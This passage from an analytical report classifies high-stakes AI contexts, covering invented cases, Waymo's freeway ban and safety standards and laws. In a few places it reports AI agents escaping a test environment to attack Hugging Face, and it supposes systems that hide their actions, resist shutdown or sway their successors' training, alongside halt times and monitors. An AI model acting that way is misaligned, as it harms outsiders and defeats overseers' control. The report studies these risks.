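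Errors can also cost more together than the sum of what each would cost alone. Suppose a cold store has four refrigeration units, any one of which could keep its $50 million worth of vaccines cool, and an AI controller starts switching them off by mistake. Each of the first three errors costs about $1,000 for a technician's visit. The fourth spoils the whole stock before anyone arrives. An assessor who had tested errors one at a time would set ρ at $1,000 and expect four errors to cost $4,000, but the actual loss is just over $50 million.

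Christiano's definition can handle this case in principle, because ρ has to cover the worst decision in any state the system can reach, including states created by its own earlier errors. This makes ρ $50 million and ρk $200 million, which is a cautious overestimate of the loss. However, the assessor can include the dangerous state only if they know about it, and Perrow argued that nobody can list all such states in a complex system.

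The delay can also change during a malfunction. Knight's staff made the router's errors more frequent when they removed the new code from seven working servers. A misaligned system might hide its actions or resist shutdown, and then the halt time engineers measured in a drill would no longer apply.

An assessor can therefore trust a large ρk more than a small one. If known failures alone could cause $1 billion in losses before the system is halted, the stakes are high regardless of what else may go wrong. If ρk is only $4,000, the assessor still has to check that errors can't combine and that the system can't reach anything more valuable.

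### Cases in which the criteria come apart

The following invented cases each lack at least one of the three criteria:

| Case | Severe harm | Complex interactions | Short response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model sets the height of a city's flood walls | Yes | No | No |
| AI characters run the economy of an online game | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI camera controls a factory press | To one worker | No | Yes |
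| AI controller opens the gates of a large dam | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI tool sets drug doses slightly wrong | Only in total | No | No |

#### Severe but slow harm

Suppose the city relies on the AI model and builds its flood walls half a metre too low. Building them takes ten years, and the first flood high enough to go over them comes ten years later. The city has twenty years to correct the error but doesn't discover it until that flood.

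An AI system that schedules bridge repairs too rarely could also cause a collapse that kills many people after twenty years, but inspectors would see rust long before then, and engineers would have time to strengthen the bridge. Both malfunctions are slow and potentially deadly, but the flood walls are the higher-stakes case because finding and fixing the error takes longer than the time available.

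Stix and colleagues define a high-stakes context by the likelihood of "rapid and unavoidable cascading failures", and the word "rapid" would exclude the flood walls. This fits badly with their description of loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem". They warn that people may be unable to say when they lost control, and that society could be on a path to serious harm before any damage appears. A more consistent definition would require the response time to exceed the response window, however long both are.

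#### Fast and complex settings that do little harm

In the online game, thousands of AI characters trade with one another every second. One bad trade can set off a crash that no designer foresaw, and the crash may be over before a moderator reads the first complaint. The company then restores the previous day's saved version, and players lose an evening's progress.

No amount of speed or complexity makes this context high-stakes, so a context must meet the severity criterion to qualify. But this example works only if events in the game can't cause harm outside it. If players can exchange the game's currency for real money, a crash could wipe out savings, and if the characters can run code on the company's servers, the harm may spread beyond the game.

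The same caution applies to tests of AI systems, which are often meant to be harmless because they run in an isolated environment. OpenAI's agents were in such an environment in July 2026 before they attacked Hugging Face. Before giving a test environment a low rating, an assessor should therefore consider how likely its isolation is to fail and what the system could reach if it did.

#### Severe, fast and simple devices

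A factory press closes in a fraction of a second when an AI camera reports that the worker's hands are clear. A wrong report can make someone lose a hand, and no supervisor could intervene in time. But the harm is limited to one worker, and the press then stops. The press is safety-critical in the engineering sense and deserves strict safeguards, such as a light barrier that doesn't rely on AI. It is not a high-stakes context in Stix and colleagues' sense, because the harm does not escalate.

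The dam controller is equally simple. It opens the gates when it shouldn't, and the water floods the towns below. Perrow placed dams among systems with linear interactions, but the failure can still kill thousands. That seems enough to make the context high-stakes, even without a chain of failures. Complexity is therefore not required when a single malfunction can cause enough harm and people can't stop it once it has started.

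Requiring all three criteria would exclude the dam. If severity and speed were enough, every factory press would be included unless the classification also set a minimum severity, which neither the definition nor the formula provides.

#### Harm from many small decisions

Suppose the AI tool sets doses of a blood thinner for 2,000 patients a day. Each dose is slightly too high and raises the patient's chance of a fatal bleed by 1 in 10,000. No doctor would notice such a small increase. If the pattern takes two years to show up in health statistics, the tool will have set 1.46 million doses by then and caused about 146 deaths.

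The product ρk accounts for this harm because k includes the time needed for detection. An assessor who looked only at the worst single decision would miss the harm. The case also has neither complex interactions nor a sudden failure, so slow detection can make a context high-stakes, as complexity or speed does in other cases.

Christiano described a harder version of the problem, in which the world has so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. Each decision by an AI system is then low-stakes, but AI systems can still cause a great deal of trouble if people don't understand what the systems are doing, because the world could get worse through many small steps that nobody recognises as harmful.

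This could happen to a bank if an AI system proposed a thousand small amendments to its lending rules over three years. A committee approves each one because it looks sensible, but by the end the rules may expose the bank to a risk that nobody on the committee can explain. Retraining the system wouldn't help, because the committee's approvals mark its proposals as good. The delay before correction has no definite end, even though the committee had plenty of time to consider each decision.

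Slowing a system down therefore lowers the stakes only if people use the extra time to find its errors. For the flood walls, that would mean having independent engineers check the height before construction begins. For the bank, it would mean reviewing the rules as a whole from time to time, not just the latest amendment.

### Whether reversibility needs its own place

People have less need to stop a harm in time if they can undo it. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore treats reversibility as a separate criterion. The paper proposes a framework for deciding how to hand tasks to AI agents. It describes tasks by eleven characteristics, including criticality, which means how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Its examples of irreversible tasks include executing a financial trade, deleting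 a database and sending an email outside the organisation. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible.

The framework separates reversibility from criticality because two failures that do the same immediate harm can need different responses. If an agent fails at a reversible part of a task, the framework may automatically reassign that part to another agent. If the failed part is both critical and irreversible, the framework requires an immediate stop or a referral to a human.

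Tomašev and colleagues also use the distinction to set permissions. For low-stakes routine tasks, which have low criticality and high reversibility, they would give trusted agents standing permission. High-stakes domains such as healthcare and critical infrastructure have high criticality and high "contextuality", meaning that tasks require a lot of background information, often sensitive. In these domains, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

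These two categories leave gaps. Opening a dam's gates is critical and irreversible, but the command may require little background information, so it doesn't clearly fit the high-stakes description. Sending a birthday greeting to the wrong client is irreversible but trivial, so it doesn't fit the low-stakes description either. The paper also uses "complexity" to mean the difficulty of the task, not the way parts of a system interact, and "duration" to mean how long the task takes, not how long people have to intervene. The response window is not one of the eleven characteristics, although the paper includes a question about how urgent the response is once a failure has occurred.

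Its most useful addition may be verifiability, which is how easily and cheaply people can check a result. This matters for the flood walls and the lending rules, where the malfunction is dangerous mainly because nobody can tell the output is wrong. The paper proposes splitting a task into smaller parts until each is easy to check. This works well for code with automatic tests, but it would not have protected the bank, whose committee could check every amendment and still miss their combined effect.

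Reversibility doesn't seem to need its own criterion for classifying a context. Severity already accounts for whether anyone can undo the harm, so a separate score would count it twice. Reversibility also affects the response window, as it did at PocketOS. An assessor should still record it separately when choosing safeguards, because a good backup can be more useful than a faster halt.

An action can also be harder to reverse when the system performs it many times. If an agent wrongly flags one database entry, a clerk can remove the flag in a minute. If it wrongly flags a million entries, removing the flags by hand takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years for one full-time clerk. A script could remove them much faster, but only if it can distinguish the wrong flags from the right ones.

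### Whether likelihood belongs in the classification

The definition by Stix and colleagues leaves out the likelihood of a malfunction, although risk is usually a combination of likelihood and severity. The omission can be defended because two systems with the same expected loss can differ in how much damage a single failure would do. Suppose one system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $1 million, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion. The expected loss is $10,000 a year for both. An insurer with thousands of similar contracts might treat them alike, but a city that could go bankrupt from a single $10 billion loss would not.

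The low figure for the second system is also much harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a yearly failure rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, an operator needs about three million years of operation without a failure, totaled across all copies of the system. The rate would have to stay constant throughout, which is doubtful for AI models that their makers update every few months. When losses are heavy-tailed, a short record without a disaster provides even less evidence.

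On the other hand, a classification that ignores likelihood altogether could become useless, because an assessor with enough imagination can connect almost any AI system to a catastrophe. For example, a typing assistant might introduce an error into a safety manual that a reactor operator reads years later. The phrase "reasonable expectation" in the definition excludes such cases, because most typing errors do no serious harm. The assessor doesn't need to estimate how often the assistant makes errors to apply it.

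It seems best for the assessor to first classify the context by what a malfunction could do there, and then use the likelihood of a malfunction to decide whether to deploy the system and with which safeguards. A reliable system may well be acceptable in a high-stakes context, but its operator has to keep proving that it is reliable. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction by listing criticality separately from uncertainty, which includes the chance of success.

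Stix and colleagues say that people should reject some extreme deployments, such as direct AI control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the likelihood of harm, the benefits or the safeguards.

### Waymo's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the driverless taxi company Waymo to stop driverless freeway operations, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for about a year. It continued to use the same AI system on city streets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

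Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two incidents that came just before the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

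The decision seems to have been based on context, since the company, the cars and the task of carrying passengers were the same on both kinds of road. Freeways differ mainly in speed. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and it gives a construction worker far less time to get out of the way.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a state rule from earlier in the year lets emergency officials order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. In that time, a car travels less than one mile at 25 miles an hour but more than two miles at 65, so an order that gives enough warning in a city could come too late for a car approaching a closed freeway lane.

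But the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, not speed, as the reason for its decision. The incursions had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and Potter reports that its June recall filing described more than a dozen such incursions. The DMV was therefore responding to how often a known malfunction occurred as well as where. City streets have construction zones too, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

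The ban also depends on supervision, because Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). So the DMV restricted only Waymo's driverless use of freeways, which is narrower than banning the software everywhere or all use of AI on freeways.

Waymo's overall safety record doesn't settle whether the ban was justified. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across all its driverless miles. Suppose human drivers covering the same miles would have had 5% of their injury crashes on freeways. Waymo could then be no safer than a human on freeways and still reach 82% overall, as long as it had 86% fewer injury crashes on other roads. The figures for each road type are hypothetical, but the example shows why a regulator needs separate data for each context.

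The case is good evidence that authorities can restrict an AI system in some contexts without banning it everywhere. It is weaker evidence for the three criteria, because the DMV acted after repeated incidents, not because it had classified freeways as high-stakes in advance. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. These conditions concern the system's performance, and a malfunction on a freeway would be just as dangerous if Waymo met them.

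### AI research as a disputed case

AI research is harder to classify than driving because the worst harm people fear from it hasn't happened. Stix and colleagues describe strong economic and strategic incentives to use AI for this work, and the fear of runaway growth, which they call a "hyperbolic capability explosion".

"Hyperbolic" here means faster than exponential growth. Instead of doubling at regular intervals, capability doubles in less time each round, because the improved system is better at research. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 24 months. Real growth would run into limits such as the supply of chips, but the response window could shrink a great deal before that. A three-month safety review would fit easily within the first doubling, but the fourth would be over in six weeks.

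This argument depends on AI speeding up its own development, and reports from 2026 differ on whether it does. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

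Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

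The two companies were partly measuring different things. OpenAI's figure measures how much work agents produce, while Google DeepMind's index measures how good the resulting models are. A large increase in one can produce a small increase in the other. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and agents do it ten times as fast, the project still takes 73% of its original time, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for training runs, becomes the bottleneck.

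The evidence therefore shows rapid automation of research tasks more clearly than runaway growth, but AI research can be a high-stakes context even without it. Agents in a research lab may be able to run code, use large amounts of computing power and communicate with other agents. Some work with models that are more capable than anything on the market and whose behaviour the company is still trying to understand.

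The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how testing AI agents can harm outsiders. It began during a test of the agents' hacking abilities, not in a product that OpenAI had released. All three criteria were present to some degree, though the damage was far below that of a national disaster. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety.

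Fortune (2026) describes experts' concerns that OpenAI may already have crossed one of its own red lines. If a model reaches a critical level of risk, OpenAI's voluntary safety policy requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This threshold depends on what a model can do. Judging by context would have given the company a reason for caution earlier, because it was running hacking tests with large numbers of agents whose isolation might fail.

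AI research as a whole is still too broad a category to label high-stakes. A system that formats a paper's references does little harm when it makes errors, even if it works in the same lab as an agent that can start training runs. The label fits research uses in which an agent could escape its test environment, change the safeguards on other models, or influence how the company trains their successors. Harm from influencing training could also be slow and hard to detect, like the error in the flood walls, because a flaw in the training data may only show up in a later model.

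OpenAI published new safeguards in November, including training without an internet connection and an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

At two decisions a second, each agent could make 70 more decisions in that time, as in the purchasing agent example, and 700 agents could make 49,000. This may be acceptable if each decision can do little harm, but not if one can release stolen passwords or start a copy of the model outside the company, because stopping the model would not undo either action.

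The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automatic monitor orders the halt. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company took days to discover that its agents had escaped. An agent that makes two decisions a second would make about 345,600 in two days, compared with 70 during the halt. For an attack like the one in July, faster detection would therefore reduce the harm far more than a faster halt.

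Research, though, is usually safe to stop, unlike driving or running a power plant. A car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash, while a lab that pauses an experiment mostly loses time and money. An AI company can therefore set its monitors to halt agents on weak evidence and accept many false alarms.

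## How safety standards and laws classify deployments

Safety standards and laws are meant to classify a system before it does any harm, whereas California restricted Waymo's freeway driving only after repeated incidents. Engineering standards classify systems by how bad an accident could be and whether anyone could prevent it in time. This classification determines how much safety work the developers must do. Laws more often list the uses they cover, which is simpler but leaves out some high-stakes uses.

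### The US military standard MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's general standard for system safety. The current edition is Change 1, from September 2023 (GlobalSpec, *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1*, 2023). The standard requires developers to assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as well as from ordinary equipment (AcqNotes, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*).

The standard sorts possible accidents into four severity categories:

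| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | Significant but reversible |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
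| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

An accident belongs in a row if it meets any one of that row's descriptions, so a loss of $10 million counts as catastrophic even if nobody gets hurt.

For hardware, assessors combine severity with probability. Software needs another method because engineers can't estimate its reliability in the same way, as the software-testing company LDRA explains. They look instead at how much control the software has, and whether anything could stop a fault from causing an accident:

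1. Autonomous software controls hazardous hardware, with no planned and safe way for anyone to detect a fault and intervene.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but independent safeguards have time to detect a fault and intervene. This category includes displays that require an operator to act immediately.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
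4. Influential software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

Severity and control together give a criticality index, where 1 is the strictest:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
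| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code and test it in depth for safety, while index 4 requires only safety testing.

The AI controller that could destroy a gas terminal with one command has an index of 1, because the accident would be catastrophic and nobody could intervene. The same AI model would have an index of 2, which is less critical, if the operator had to confirm each command and several independent safeguards covered each hazard.

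Severity affects the index more than time to intervene does. A catastrophic hazard has an index of 1 whether or not independent safeguards have time to act, and it is rated less critical only when there are several independent safeguards. A negligible hazard stays at index 4 however little time there is to intervene. Complexity has no separate column, but the definition of autonomous software includes complex software with many interfaces and time-critical safety functions.

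The index also leaves out the probability that the software fails, which fits with classifying a context by what a malfunction could do there. In conference slides on the standard, Smith notes that analysts typically assume software always fails when they calculate the chance of an accident. The index's main weakness is that its top severity category covers both a forklift that could kill one worker and a dam that could drown a town.

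### The possibility of avoiding harm in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry. The second edition dates from 2010, and the International Electrotechnical Commission has been preparing a third. The standard assigns each safety function, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that acts only occasionally may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level allows one-tenth as many failures.

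One way to choose the level is a risk graph, a branching diagram that an assessor follows by answering four questions:

- How bad would the consequences be, from a minor injury to many deaths?
- How often, and for how long, are people in the danger zone?
- Could people still avoid the hazardous event?
- How often would the event occur without the safety function?

The third question has two possible answers, "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible". The assessor considers whether skilled people supervise the process, how quickly the danger develops, how easily people would recognise it, and whether they could escape. A slow danger can therefore be rated almost impossible to avoid if nobody recognises it, and the flood walls in the previous section should be rated this way.

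IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, gives guidance on when an assessor may assume that people can avoid the harm. Something must alert operators that the safety system has failed, they must have an independent way to shut down the process or get everyone to safety, and they must have more than an hour to act, or a shorter time that is definitely enough. PocketOS is a software company, but the deletion of its database in nine seconds would have failed all three conditions.

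In a typical risk graph, a rating of "almost impossible" raises the required SIL by one, so the safety function has to be ten times as reliable. This single step is crude because, with the response times from the lognormal example, a supervisor with a 10-second window would be too late more than 60 times as often as one with two minutes.

### Classifying a driving function under ISO 26262

Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. It rates each hazardous event on three scales:

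- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (a situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers or other people on the road could avoid the harm). C1 means that at least 99% could.

A table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. If no rating is zero, adding the three ratings gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

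Suppose an AI system keeps a car in its lane, and the malfunction is an unwanted turn towards oncoming traffic:

1. The assessor chooses a driving situation, here a two-lane country road at 90 kilometres an hour.
2. A head-on collision at that speed would probably be fatal, so severity is S3.
3. Many people spend more than 10% of their driving time on such roads, so exposure is E4.
4. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at one metre a second, it crosses the line in 0.85 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. More than a tenth would probably be too late, so controllability is C3.
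5. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

Engineers could limit the steering force so that a driver with both hands on the wheel can easily hold the car straight. If tests showed that 99% of drivers managed this, controllability would be C1 and the function would need only ASIL B. This wouldn't work for a driverless taxi, because nobody is holding the wheel.

Of these three standards, ISO 26262 gives the most weight to the response window, since assessors have to estimate how many people would avoid the harm. But it is poorly suited to faults that many cars share. Its severity scale measures how badly a person gets hurt, so a fault that kills a thousand people gets the same top rating, S3, as a fault that kills one. Assessors must also ignore how many vehicles have the function when they estimate exposure. A situation that is very rare for one car can therefore receive a low class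 even if it occurs every day somewhere in a fleet of millions.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a 2025 paper on using the car standard for military vehicles, says that the military standard gives little detail on how safeguards should vary with risk. Borrowing the car standard's methods may help, but it also brings in a scale made for road accidents.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

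ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which covers industry in general, mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against using it for this at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, has a fuller scheme that classifies AI in two ways.

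Its usage levels describe what the AI does. At the highest level, AI makes automated decisions inside a safety function. At lower levels, it might only run diagnostics or help engineers develop the function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by causing more emergencies. At level D, separation and controls on the AI's behaviour prevent it from affecting the function.

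The technology classes describe whether engineers know how to make the AI safe enough. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody has identified adequate methods for Class III. A large language model would probably belong in Class III for most safety functions, because nobody can yet fully specify or test its behaviour.

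A deployer with Class III technology can still use it at level D. On the factory press, an AI camera could decide when to start the machine while an ordinary light barrier stopped it whenever a hand got too close. The light barrier would be the safety function, and engineers could assess it with the usual methods.

The report offers guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples.

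### The two routes in the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it can be a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one. In either case, the product must need a third-party safety assessment. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement.

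A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a company sells a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything, the assistant's intended purpose includes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't change that if the advertising promotes those uses. A deployer that gives the system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

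A system's intended purpose is easier to check than its actual use, but the use can diverge from the purpose, as when doctors gradually come to rely on a diagnostic aid.

According to the European Commission, a provider can't lower a system's risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved, but under MIL-STD-882E and ISO 26262, the class may be lower if a person can intervene in time. The European approach seems safer for AI agents, given how often people approve dangerous commands, but it gives companies less reward for effective supervision.

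### Safety components of critical infrastructure

The infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act, a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its malfunction would endanger people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes.

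The second meaning is close to the severity criterion for a high-stakes context. The law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes the definition as expansive for products. For infrastructure, however, the draft guidelines rely almost entirely on the first meaning. They require the AI to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, by performing one of six functions such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only improve efficiency or cybersecurity don't qualify.

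A member state must also have designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same system falls outside the entry if an operator without that designation uses it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The condition makes some sense, because a failure at a large utility can affect more people. But the supplier may not know which class applies, since an operator doesn't have to disclose its designation.

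The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how hard it is to distinguish high-risk systems from others. An AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, and so is a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid's data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. But another anomaly detector is not, because a human operator checks its findings and it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Both detectors inform human decisions, so a provider could reasonably classify a new one either way.

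The most doubtful example is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead grid operators, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still excludes the system because it has no direct link to the harm. Perrow's theory suggests that indirect links deserve more weight, since small failures spread through them in a complex system.

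A passage in the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes safety components as protecting infrastructure but "not necessary" for it to function. A literal reading would cover an AI alarm that monitors a power grid but exclude an AI controller that runs it, although the controller could do more damage. The controller should still qualify under the consequence-based meaning, and a court could well prefer that reading.

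Under the draft guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This resembles the "redundant" category in MIL-STD-882E, but that standard requires independent safeguards, and a backup running the same AI model would not be independent.

### Exemptions, additions and exclusions

A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if the system only does one of four things:

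- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, under the supervision of national authorities. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or performance at work.

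The European Commission gives the example of software that scans visa applications, files the documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. This software can be exempt, but not if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", because an official might then overlook something important. The distinction is similar to that between an archive system that only transcribes documents and one that also answers questions about them.

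The guidelines treat several AI agents as one system if together they influence a decision in a high-risk use, so providers can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. This is the closest the classification comes to addressing interactive complexity, although the rule concerns the parts' shared purpose and not the unexpected ways they might affect each other.

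The Commission can add new uses to the list within its eight existing areas if their risk is at least as great as that of uses already on it. The Act gives the Commission eleven factors to consider, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether a person can override the system, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome. Time to respond counts only so far as it affects whether a person can override the system.

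The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore excludes both of Stix and colleagues' military examples, the archive system and the targeting system. If a product also has civilian uses, the Act still covers those uses. The exclusion does not depend on how dangerous a system is, so the lack of a high-risk label is not evidence that a military system is low-stakes.

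### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

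Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the rules. It is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

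Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private utility could install an AI safety system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new requirements. Providers of AI models may find this exemption harder to use because they update their models often, and an update might count as a significant change.

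Under the regulation, AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its malfunction "would endanger health and safety". A program that sets a turbine's speed to save fuel would probably still count if an error could make the turbine break apart.

This wording makes it harder to defend the narrow reading of infrastructure in the draft guidelines, which date from May 2026, before the regulation was final. A grid operator could argue that a bad forecast doesn't endanger anyone by itself, while a regulator could reply that a blackout does. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. The Commission took comments until 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance company Secure Privacy, says the final guidelines are due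 by the end of the year.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that AI in a machine could previously face two overlapping sets of rules. An AI safety camera on a factory press can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These should preserve the protection, but its strength will depend on what the Commission writes.

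### "High-impact AI" in the US government

The US government uses a broader test for its own agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. This includes effects on health, critical infrastructure, access to government services, and strategic assets such as classified information.

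The memorandum also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as controlling safety-critical functions of dams or power grids. An agency can rebut the presumption by showing that its particular use doesn't meet the definition. As in Europe, the label can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency must test high-impact AI and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it and provide human oversight. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver.

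The test depends on how an agency uses the output, so it can cover a use that the supplier never intended. But "principal basis" is hard to define precisely. An AI flood forecast may not qualify while staff at a federal dam treat it as one of five sources. It does qualify once they stop reading the other four, even though nobody has made a decision that would prompt a new classification.

The memorandum covers only federal agencies, and it exempts national security systems. An AI controller at a privately owned power plant is outside it.

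### Lists compared with criteria

The invented cases from the previous section show how differently a list and a set of criteria can treat the same deployment. The classes below are approximate, and the military standard serves only as an example of criteria:

| Case | MIL-STD-882E index | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI model advises on the height of flood walls | 3 | Not on the list |
| AI characters run a game's economy | 4 or 5 | Not on the list |
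| AI camera controls a factory press | 1 | High-risk, but mostly under machinery law |
| AI controller opens a dam's gates | 1 | Depends on the dam's purpose, the operator and the meaning of "safety component" |
| AI tool sets drug doses | 1 | High-risk as a medical device |

The list omits the flood walls, although an error there could drown thousands of people. The criteria include them but give them just a 3, because the model only advises engineers. Neither method accounts well for an error that nobody notices for twenty years. The criteria also put the press and the dam in the same class, so their flexibility doesn't guarantee that they distinguish a local accident from a disaster.

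A list should be more predictable than a risk estimate, because a company that sells software for sorting job applications can look up that use in Annex III without estimating how many people an error would harm. But many systems are hard to match to an entry. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in businesses under drafts of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. Critical infrastructure was one of the main sources of doubt.

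The final Act and the draft guidelines have settled some of those questions, so the share may now be lower, but the two grid anomaly detectors suggest that it isn't close to zero.

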